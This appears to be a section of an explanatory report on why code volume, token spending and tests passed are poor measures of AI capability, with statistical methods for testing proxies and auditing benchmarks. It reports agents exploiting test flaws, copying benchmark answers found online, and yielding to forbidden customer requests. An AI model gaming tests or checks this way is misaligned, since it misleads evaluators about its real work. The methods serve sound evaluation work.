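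Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The rate for other changes had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 level, so AI authorship can't fully explain the decline.

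AI probably caused only part of the doubling. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the researchers estimate that developers produced 46% more at the level of AI use they had reached by April 2026. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the estimates range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The company was a favourable setting, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In code dating from before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

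Token spending would have made the gains look much larger. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Token spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Developers who used AI more gained more, which gives some support to DORA's argument about adoption, though productive developers may also find more uses for AI.

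The two studies found similar increases in pull requests, 2.5-fold in one and 2.1-fold in the other. Demirer and colleagues then followed the work through to releases and users, where most of the gain disappeared. He, Agarwal and colleagues instead checked whether developers later undid the work, and found no sign of a problem. That result doesn't establish that the company's customers received twice as much useful software.

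### A browser described by its lines of code

Companies also use code volume and running time to advertise what their AI can do. On 14 January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an account of hundreds of agents building a web browser "from scratch". Lin wrote in the post that the agents had run for close to a week and produced over 1 million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin linked to the code but did not explain how to run it or say how well it worked.

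Two days later, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) adds that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly, and that the project had accepted recent changes even though its automated checks were failing. The post also suggests that the browser had never compiled. The 100 commits don't show this, because the agents made thousands of commits an hour at their peak, so 100 could represent a few minutes' work.

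Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, replied on the forum Hacker News that the project was research into how agents work together. He said the system sometimes left the code incomplete but did converge, and he published a newer version that fixed the build. In an interview for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), he explained that requiring every commit to compile would have slowed the agents down, so he had accepted a steady rate of small errors instead.

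The software developer Simon Willison built and ran the newer version on 19 January. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) found that pages were legible and looked mostly correct, with some obvious glitches. JavaScript, which many websites need, did not work because one agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part of the browser. The browser also relied on outside libraries for some of its page layout. Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of this code themselves and began removing the libraries.

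The claim about code volume was accurate, but it did not show whether the browser worked, since the version that failed to build and the one that ran a few days later both had over a million lines. After the dispute, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent and produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines, without outside code libraries. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026), Willison calls it "a very solid basic renderer". Cursor's project had about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many, but it also attempted much more, including its own JavaScript engine. Although the projects are too different to rank on this basis, the comparison shows that displaying simple pages takes far less code than Cursor's figure might suggest.

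The week of unattended work is just as hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) concluded from it that agents could mostly keep a project moving for days without losing track of the task. But once the system had started, people could only stop it, not redirect it, and Lin noted that agents occasionally ran for far too long. AISI's task lengths for hacking agents are different because they measure how long a skilled person would need to do the work the agent completed.

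Lin's post also said that, in another project, an agent had made video rendering in a Cursor product 25 times faster, and that the company had merged the code. This claim is more informative because it concerns what the software does, though the measurement is the company's own.

### Laboratories' figures on their own use of AI

AI laboratories publish similar figures about their own research. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

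Both figures measure activity. A 90% share could mean that engineers write as much code as before and Claude adds nine times that amount, or that total output hasn't changed and Claude now writes most of it. The 45-fold increase rules out unchanged volume. But in Demirer and colleagues' data, a 17-fold increase in lines accompanied only a 1.3-fold increase in releases. Anthropic may convert more of its code into results than those developers did, but the line count doesn't measure results.

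In a September post, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is closer to a measure of capability, since leading work takes more than writing code. But it still measures who did the work, not how well the research turned out, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

OpenAI published both an activity measure and an outcome measure in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

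The completion rate is much better evidence of capability than the spending, but it depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 68%, with no improvement at either. A rising rate is stronger evidence of improvement when the mix of tasks stays the same.

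Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen steadily.

| Laboratory | Figure | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 90% of code contributions written by Claude | Activity |
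| Anthropic | Over 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Activity |
| Anthropic | 26% of AI research and development work led by Claude | Activity, by role |
| OpenAI | $2,400 of AI a day for the median researcher | Activity |
| OpenAI | 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks completed | Outcome of single tasks |
| Google DeepMind | Most production code written by AI | Activity |
| Google DeepMind | Steady growth in the capability index | Outcome of the research as a whole |

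Google DeepMind's report is a counterexample to the idea that a high share of AI-written code means faster research. AI may still have contributed, because progress might have slowed without it as the remaining problems became harder. The laboratory credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said in an interview reported by The News International in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. An index of finished models can't settle the disagreement, because it measures how fast they improved but not how fast they would have improved without AI.

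## How to test whether a proxy has the wrong sign

An evaluator using token counts, tool calls or tests passed as a proxy can test whether a higher count indicates lower capability for a given purpose. The test requires logged runs, expert verdicts on some of them, and the ability to rerun the system under changed conditions. Its steps catch different faults, so a proxy that passes one step can still fail the next.

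### Name the decision

A correlation is useful only if it compares the same things as the decision it is meant to support.

| Decision | Comparison that matters | One observation |
|---|---|---|
| Which system to buy | Average proxy and average success across systems | One system |
| Which of several runs to accept | Proxy and success across repeated runs of one task | One run, relative to the others on its task |
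| Whether a product is improving | Change in proxy and change in success between versions | One new version |
| Whether to reward a high count | Success when someone deliberately raises the count | One task, with and without the change |

This step requires no data, but it can show that the available data won't answer the question. A buyer comparing ten systems has ten observations, even if each system has made 1,000 runs. With so few, the true correlation must be about −0.8 for the buyer to have an 80% chance of telling it from zero. The buyer would do better to have experts judge the systems' work directly and ignore the proxy.

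### Collect reference judgments

The evaluator next has experts judge a random sample of runs, which should include low, middling and high proxy values. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute of veterinary epidemiology, notes that restricting the sampled range weakens a correlation. If the correlation is −0.4 over all runs, a sample with half the spread of proxy values will show only about −0.21. The evaluator would then need about 170 runs to detect the correlation, instead of 47.

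Oversampling runs with extreme proxy values exaggerates the correlation, so the evaluator should weight each band of runs by its share of the whole set. The sample should also include runs from the middle, because success may rise with the proxy and then fall, and comparing only the two ends would miss this. The evaluator should not sample only from runs that a grader has passed, since that selection can itself reverse a correlation.

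*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends that raters see neither the automated results nor what the researcher expects to find. For a proxy test, this means hiding the token and tool-call counts. Mixing in work of known quality, as METR did with accepted human patches, also helps show how strict the expert raters are.

### Estimate the sign with a margin of error

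A sample correlation r has an awkward distribution, so statisticians usually convert it with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For N independent runs, z is approximately normal with variance 1/(N − 3), as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains. The 95% interval is therefore z ± 1.96/√(N − 3), with both ends converted back to correlations. If r is −0.2 in 50 runs, the interval is −0.45 to +0.08, so the sign is still unknown. With the same r in 194 runs, the interval is −0.33 to −0.06, which is entirely below zero.

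The same formula gives the sample size. To exclude zero, the sample's z must be at least 1.96 standard errors away from it. For an 80% chance of this, known as 80% *power*, the true z must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The true z must therefore equal 2.80/√(N − 3), which gives

N = (2.80 / z)² + 3

For r = −0.2, the size of z is ½ · ln(1.2/0.8), or 0.2027, and N is about 194.

This assumes perfect verdicts. The *reliability* R of a set of verdicts is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between runs. If the experts' errors are unrelated to the proxy, they leave its covariance with the verdicts unchanged but increase the verdicts' standard deviation by a factor of 1/√R. The observed correlation is then

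r observed = r true · √R

With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.2 appears as −0.141. Its Fisher z is 0.1424 in absolute value, and the required sample rises to about 390. The last column of the table uses the 10.8 minutes per task that Vaghasiya and colleagues recorded for expert review of agent logs.

| True correlation | Runs needed, perfect verdicts | Runs needed, reliability 0.5 | Expert hours, reliability 0.5 |
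|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 783 | 1,568 | 282 |
| −0.2 | 194 | 390 | 70 |
| −0.3 | 85 | 172 | 31 |
| −0.5 | 29 | 60 | 11 |

The formulas assume that both quantities are normally distributed. A pass/fail verdict isn't, so these numbers are a guide.

Having two experts judge each run would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and reduce the number of runs needed from 390 to about 292. But it would take 584 verdicts instead of 390, so when expert time is the main constraint, it is better to judge more runs once each.

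More runs do not help if the experts' errors depend on the proxy. Suppose answer length and real success correlate at −0.2, but the experts like long answers, so each standard deviation of extra length raises their verdicts by 0.3 standard deviations. The correlation between length and their verdicts would then be about +0.10, and a larger sample would make the wrong sign look more certain.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

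The formula for N also assumes that the runs are independent, but ten runs of one task share that task's difficulty. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this dependence as the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.4955 to 0.7118 on FRAMES, two sets of questions that require searching and reasoning.

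For n tasks with T runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance within them. It follows that nT runs carry as much information as nT / [1 + (T − 1) · ICC] independent ones. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5 made 64 runs on each of 26 questions, with an ICC of 0.629. Those 1,664 runs are worth about 41 independent ones as evidence about similar questions in general. The standard error of GPT-5's 44.2% success rate is then about 7.8 percentage points. A simpler formula in the same paper treats every run as independent and would give 1.2.

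For a fixed total number of runs, using more tasks is better than running each task more times. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. They assume an intraclass correlation of about 0.83, higher than any they measured, but at 0.5 the reduction is still 65%.

Running the same tasks repeatedly reduces the effective sample size less for a correlation than for a mean, because the reduction depends roughly on the product of the proxy's intraclass correlation (ICC) and the verdicts' ICC. If these are 0.7 and 0.6, 200 runs spread over 20 tasks count as about 42 independent runs. Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs when they calculate the interval.

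An evaluator who wants to choose among runs of one task can first subtract each task's averages. This is the fixed-effects method described for reasoning length. It removes the effect of difficulty shared by a task's runs, but is equivalent to losing about one observation per task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also subtracts task means before pooling, because differences between tasks would otherwise inflate its estimate of how consistent agents are.

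### Change the proxy on purpose

So far the evaluator knows only whether the proxy and success move together in existing runs. To learn what raising the proxy does, the evaluator has to raise it, most simply by padding a finished answer with text that adds nothing. If the grader's score rises and the experts' verdict doesn't, the grader is rewarding length. Showing the experts both versions also tests them for a bias toward length, which a larger sample can't remove.

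To test for the opposite error, the evaluator can cut a section from a report or disable a feature in a program, then see whether the score falls. Researchers used this method in the data-table experiment to confirm that parts of some libraries were unused.

Changing the token budget or the prompt affects how the agent works, so the evaluator has to run the tasks again. Running the same tasks under both conditions allows a paired comparison, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. If n₁ tasks go from failure to success and n₂ go from success to failure, McNemar's test calculates

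χ² = (|n₁ − n₂| − 1)² / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose a prompt that demands more tool calls makes 18 failed tasks succeed and 36 successful tasks fail. McNemar's test with continuity correction subtracts 1 from the difference between these counts, squares the result and divides by their total, which gives 17²/54, or 5.35. If the prompt had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this result is good evidence that the prompt did harm.

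That would not prove that extra tool calls are harmful in general. The prompt may have added pointless calls, while a better search tool might have led to useful ones. An intervention tests only one way of raising the proxy, so the evaluator should choose the one developers or employees are most likely to use.

### Select harder and harder on the proxy

A proxy can be positively correlated with success in ordinary runs and still fail when someone uses it to pick the highest-scoring attempts. To test for this, the evaluator generates 64 attempts at each task and picks the one with the highest proxy score from sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64. Experts then judge only the selected attempts. With 100 tasks, this takes 6,400 runs but at most 400 expert judgments.

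A hypothetical coding agent fails at its task in 59% of attempts but passes 10 tests. In 40%, it completes the task and passes 20. In the remaining 1%, it exploits a flaw in the tests and passes 30 without completing the task.

| Attempts to choose from | Average tests passed by the chosen attempt | Chosen attempts that did the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 40% |
| 4 | 19.2 | 84% |
| 16 | 21.5 | 85% |
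| 64 | 24.7 | 53% |

The chosen attempt does the job if at least one of the N attempts succeeds and none exploits the flaw. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.59^N, which peaks at 91% when N is 8. An evaluator who sees the success rate fall between two values of N should therefore test values in between to find where the fall begins.

Across single attempts, the number of tests passed correlates with success at +0.92. A random sample of 194 attempts would contain about two exploits, too few to change the sign of the estimated correlation. The sweep finds them because it selects the highest-scoring attempts, where exploits are concentrated.

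A sweep can still miss rarer faults. If the agent exploited the flaw once in 1,000 attempts, only 6% of the sets of 64 would include an exploit. The result also applies only to selection about as strong as best-of-64. Reinforcement learning can apply much stronger selection and produce behaviour that the original model almost never shows, so a proxy that passes a best-of-64 test may still fail as a training reward.

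### Look for items that stronger systems fail

When the proxy is a benchmark score, some of the benchmark's questions may have the wrong sign even if the total score doesn't. Exam designers look for such questions with the *item-total correlation*, the correlation across test-takers between passing one question and the total score. A negative value means that test-takers with higher totals tend to pass that question less often.

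Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive why the value should be positive. Reporting one total assumes that it captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability. Under that assumption, the chance that model i passes question j must have the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − z_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability and z_j the question's difficulty. The chance of passing every question then rises with the same ability, so no two questions can have a negative covariance. A question's covariance with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with all the others, and must therefore be positive. On a short benchmark, it is safer to leave the question out of the total, so that it isn't correlated with itself.

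One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asks for a story about a scheming "bird", slang for a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds did better than models that understood the slang. For one question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although prices in the question had two decimals. Correcting such faults can change a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from bottom to second after an earlier revision of GSM8K.

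Truong and colleagues had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% had clear flaws. The team chose the questions with a related statistic, the average *tetrachoric correlation*, which estimates from pass/fail results how strongly the abilities behind two questions are related. The item-total correlation could have a different precision. Flaws can also be common in questions that weren't chosen for being suspicious. A review of the first 100 GSM8K questions found about 30% invalid, nearly all because of the grader.

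Truong and colleagues recommend using this method with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes. Even with 60 independent models, a sound question with a true item-total correlation of 0.2 would show a negative correlation about 6% of the time. On a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, the method would wrongly flag about 60, so an expert has to check each flagged question before anyone deletes it.

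Some negative values are legitimate, because a benchmark may test two skills that conflict, such as acting on requests and refusing forbidden ones. The statistic also does not detect flaws that stronger models exploit more often, since the faulty question would then correlate positively with the total score.

### Read the logs

A statistic can identify a suspicious task, but someone has to read the logs to find out what happened. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that no benchmark designer can foresee every shortcut. In a paper written in May, they set out four principles:

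- Decide whether the analysis is about the accuracy of the score, performance in real use, or safety.
- Check that the log contains everything needed, including the agent's full instructions.
- Write precise rules for labelling a behaviour, and check the labels against human judgments on logs that did not shape the rules.
- Compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, without claiming that it caused the result unless there was an experiment.

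The last comparison can quickly show whether a fault affects the score. If agents exploit a loophole almost only in runs that fail anyway, the loophole isn't inflating their success rate.

The paper describes errors that made scores too high or too low. Web agents found benchmark datasets online and copied the answers, which inflated their scores. On CORE-Bench, overly strict limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. In a cybersecurity test, installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%.

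In their main case study, Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and that more capable agents failed more often. Two language models then read the logs and the answer keys, and the researchers checked each task. They judged 25 tasks to be flawed. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's rules, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

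Without these tasks, the average *pass^5*, the chance that an agent succeeds five times out of five, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies a pass^5 of under 2% on the excluded tasks. However, the automated review considered only runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, so it could not find tasks that were too easy to pass, such as those an agent can pass by doing nothing.

The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the rules forbid. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often, which would matter to an airline.

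Nobody can read every log, so it makes sense to start with the runs that fit the proxy worst, such as failures with a very high count and successes with a very low one. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, runs close to a limit, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one.

Language models can narrow the search for flawed tasks, but their labels need checking before anyone treats them as final. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 92% of those the researchers judged flawed, but about a third of its flags were wrong by the same standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, including 96% of the flawed ones, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

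### Score tool use, completion and outcome separately

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose giving each run three scores instead of one: whether the agent used its tools correctly, whether it completed the task, and whether the result can be verified. For example, if a customer asks an agent to cancel two bookings and confirm the refunds, the second score would measure whether it did both.

| What happened | Tool use | Task completion | Verified outcome |
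|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels both, and both refunds appear | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent makes valid calls but cancels only one booking | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The agent cancels both and confirms, but the payment system drops a refund | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The agent makes a faulty call, corrects it, and both refunds appear | Fail | Pass | Pass |

A tool-use score would rank the last run below the other three, although the customer got what they wanted. Keeping the scores separate lets an evaluator calculate how well tool use predicts verified outcomes in the same data. Averaging them would hide that relationship and give two-thirds of the marks to the run with the lost refund.

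In the Tool-Veritas benchmark, a model judges the agent's communication, but it can't override a failed software check of the outcome. The benchmark also records separately whether the agent succeeded at once or only after correcting a failed call, so clumsy tool use is visible but doesn't count as failure.

### Expert verdicts as proxies, and their cost

One objection is that expert verdicts are proxies too. Kirgis and colleagues compared their τ-bench review with an independent one by Amazon, and the two teams disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks. Checking experts against other experts could continue indefinitely, because each new verdict would also be a proxy.

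The expert verdicts don't have to be perfect, though. How accurate they must be depends on the limits that two correlations place on a third. Suppose the verdicts correlate with real success at 0.9. If the proxy correlates with the verdicts at −0.5, its correlation with real success must lie between about −0.83 and −0.07, so it is negative whatever the experts' errors are. If the proxy correlates with the verdicts at only −0.2, the range is −0.61 to +0.25. A weak negative result is therefore convincing only if there is reason to think the experts' errors are unrelated to the proxy, which the padding test can check.

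Later events can serve as a second standard, such as whether a customer came back with the same problem or whether a developer had to undo a change. These outcomes take time to appear and give only a partial picture, but they are unlikely to be biased toward long answers in the way an expert's judgment can be.

The time required is a stronger objection when the correlation is weak, since 70 hours of expert work is a lot for one proxy. Severe reversals are faster to find. A correlation of −0.5 takes about 11 hours to detect even with unreliable verdicts, so an evaluator can begin with 60 runs and continue only if the answer still matters. Kirgis and colleagues add that reading a few existing logs closely is more informative than paying for additional runs. They don't measure this, but their case study supports it, because more runs on the 25 flawed tasks would only have repeated the same errors.

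### Audit trails and corrections that become targets

Any correction evaluators publish can become a new target. For example, the length correction in AlpacaEval raised the score of a short constant answer. Replacing a benchmark can fail in the same way. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI's recommendation to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro lasted only five months, and that OpenAI did not publish the labels for individual tasks from either audit.

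Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should include a second score for that part. Evaluators can look for leaks by comparing scores on questions that closely resemble training data with scores on those that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two older coding benchmarks.

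The rule would also cover companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't disclose what the test contains or how anyone checked it, so outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better work.

An audit trail makes errors easier to find but does not stop anyone from exploiting the benchmark. Publishing full logs could also leak the answers, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details from the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. They also call for a standard log format, better analysis tools, a public register of each benchmark's known faults, and the release of logs with every new model or benchmark. The companies that deploy agents would help define which failures matter. Evaluators can protect their corrections by publishing the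 method while keeping some of the judged tasks private.

### When to repeat the test

A result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the intraclass correlation on GAIA's hardest questions rose from 0.304 to 0.629, which changed the sample-size calculation. When Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores in a hacking test, a search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because models of different generations refuse in different ways. They advise rechecking an automated log reader whenever the model behind it changes. Truong and colleagues recommend adding new models to the item analysis every quarter.

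A change of prompt, tools or effort setting is also a reason to repeat the test, as is a decision to reward the proxy. Comparing model generations takes fewer runs than measuring a weak correlation precisely. If the true correlation went from +0.2 to −0.2, about 100 independently judged runs from each generation would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, or about 200 from each if the verdicts had a reliability of 0.5.
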